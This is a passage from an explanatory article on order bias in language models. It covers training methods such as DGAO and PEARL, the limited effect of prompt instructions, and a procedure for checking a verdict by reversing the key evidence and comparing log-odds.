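The simplest way to train a model to depend less on order is to show it every example in several orders. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, found that this could make answers more consistent but less accurate. They proposed Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely.

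For each question, DGAO puts the context in eight random orders and generates one answer per order, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The eight answers form a group. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = α × (group average − batch average) + (1 − α) × (reward − group average)

The first term is meant to reward groups that are correct in many orders, and the second rewards correct answers within a group. The main experiments set α to 0.5, which cancels the group average and leaves 0.5 × (reward − batch average). Suppose a batch has two questions, and the model answers one correctly in all eight orders and the other in two. The batch average is 10/16 = 0.625, so every correct answer gets an advantage of 0.1875, whichever question it belongs to. By the published formula, then, the tested version has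 no separate reward for stability. It rewards correct answers under many orders, measured against the average for the whole batch instead of the average for the same question.

This table gives accuracy and consistency in percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Consistency is the average share of the eight answers that match the most common one.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on eight orders | DGAO |
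|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (documents) | 58.7 / 81.2 | 56.3 / 86.5 | 62.5 / 84.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (documents) | 73.7 / 89.0 | 58.1 / 82.6 | 75.4 / 89.6 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 89.5 / 99.1 | 87.6 / 99.1 | 90.6 / 99.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 22.9 / 56.8 | 14.4 / 58.0 | 23.2 / 58.5 |
| CM17K (mathematics) | 15.1 / 70.5 | 10.0 / 77.1 | 15.2 / 70.6 |

Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DGAO improved accuracy by 3.3 to 3.8 points on SearchQA and by less than 2 on the other tasks. Even on SearchQA, consistency rose only slightly, with about 6.8 of the eight answers agreeing instead of 6.5. Raising α to 0.8, which does reward the group average, increased consistency on SearchQA to 87.5% but lowered accuracy to 59.8%.

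The comparison isn't entirely fair to the simpler methods. Fine-tuning on eight orders went through each question 24 times, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning, so the drop in accuracy may come from overfitting rather than from training for consistency. The amount of training for DGAO differed from both, and it took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, though it adds no computation when the trained model answers a question. In the document tasks, only one of the five documents was relevant, so the results are mostly about finding evidence rather than weighing it.

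PEARL found that harmful orders of worked examples could halve a model's score, and it also used such orders for training. It trains the model to minimise its loss under the worst order of the worked examples in each prompt. A small network proposes an order that the model handles badly, the model trains on it, and the two continue to train against each other. This protects against someone deliberately choosing a harmful order more directly than averaging does, but only for orders like those the small network finds. The reordering must also leave the correct answer unchanged, or the model will learn to ignore order where it matters.

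Developers can also influence the bias by changing where relevant material appears in ordinary training data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned search models on passages with the relevant text at the beginning, at the end or spread evenly. The models did best when the relevant text was near the position emphasised in training, and performance varied less with position when the training text was spread evenly. These models only match passages to queries, so we don't know whether the same method would work for judgement.

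### Instructions and longer reasoning

Telling a model to ignore the order does very little. When Chu and colleagues added such an instruction to Llama-3.2-3B's prompts, accuracy and consistency changed by less than 0.4 points on all five tasks. Most of the prompt variants in the guilt-rating study were also ineffective.

Written reasoning has a better record, but it works best when it puts the evidence into a form that doesn't depend on order, as when models counted heads and tails. General reflection helped much less. It is therefore worth asking the model to list the items, with the direction and strength of each, before it gives a verdict, and checking that list, because mistakes in it may carry over into the verdict.

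Asking a model to put the evidence into a standard order without writing it out is less promising. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that the causal mask prevents a left-to-right transformer made only of attention layers from undoing a known shuffle. Real models also have other layers, so the proof doesn't directly cover them, but a sorting program is more reliable and takes less compute.

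### Reversing the key evidence

Users who can't retrain a model or afford many orders can still check an important verdict by reversing the evidence that matters most:

1. Pick the strongest item or group of items on each side, and make sure that swapping them leaves the task unchanged.
2. Ask for the credence several times in each order, in new conversations, with everything else in the same place and no intermediate judgement.
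3. Convert the credences to log-odds and compare the difference between the two averages with the spread among identical runs.

If the user runs each order r times, and identical runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two orders' averages has a standard error of s × √(2/r). If the warehouse reasoner is also noisy, with s equal to 1 deciban, and the user runs each order five times, the standard error is 0.63 decibans. Suppose the averages are −1.8 decibans with the petrol first and +3.6 with the log first. The difference of 5.4 is more than eight standard errors, so noise can't plausibly explain it.

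The verdict changes here as well, from "probably not deliberate" to "probably deliberate". A changed verdict can mean that the case is close or that the model is unreliable, and the size of the shift helps to tell which. If the log-odds cross the threshold with a shift of half a deciban, the evidence is nearly balanced and any small disturbance would have changed the verdict. A shift of 5 decibans is as large as the weight of a fairly strong finding, so the model's judgement of this material deserves little trust, even if the correct answer is near the threshold. In both cases, the user should look for more evidence or have a person decide, and should choose between these before running the check, to avoid the temptation to keep whichever order gives the preferred answer.

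An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence. Reversing the order can miss a U-shaped bias, so with a long file it also helps to move an important item from the middle to the end. A model can also be wrong in both orders. In the Qwen3 experiment, answers that stayed the same across orders were more likely to be correct, but agreement predicted correctness only slightly better than the model's confidence in a single run did.
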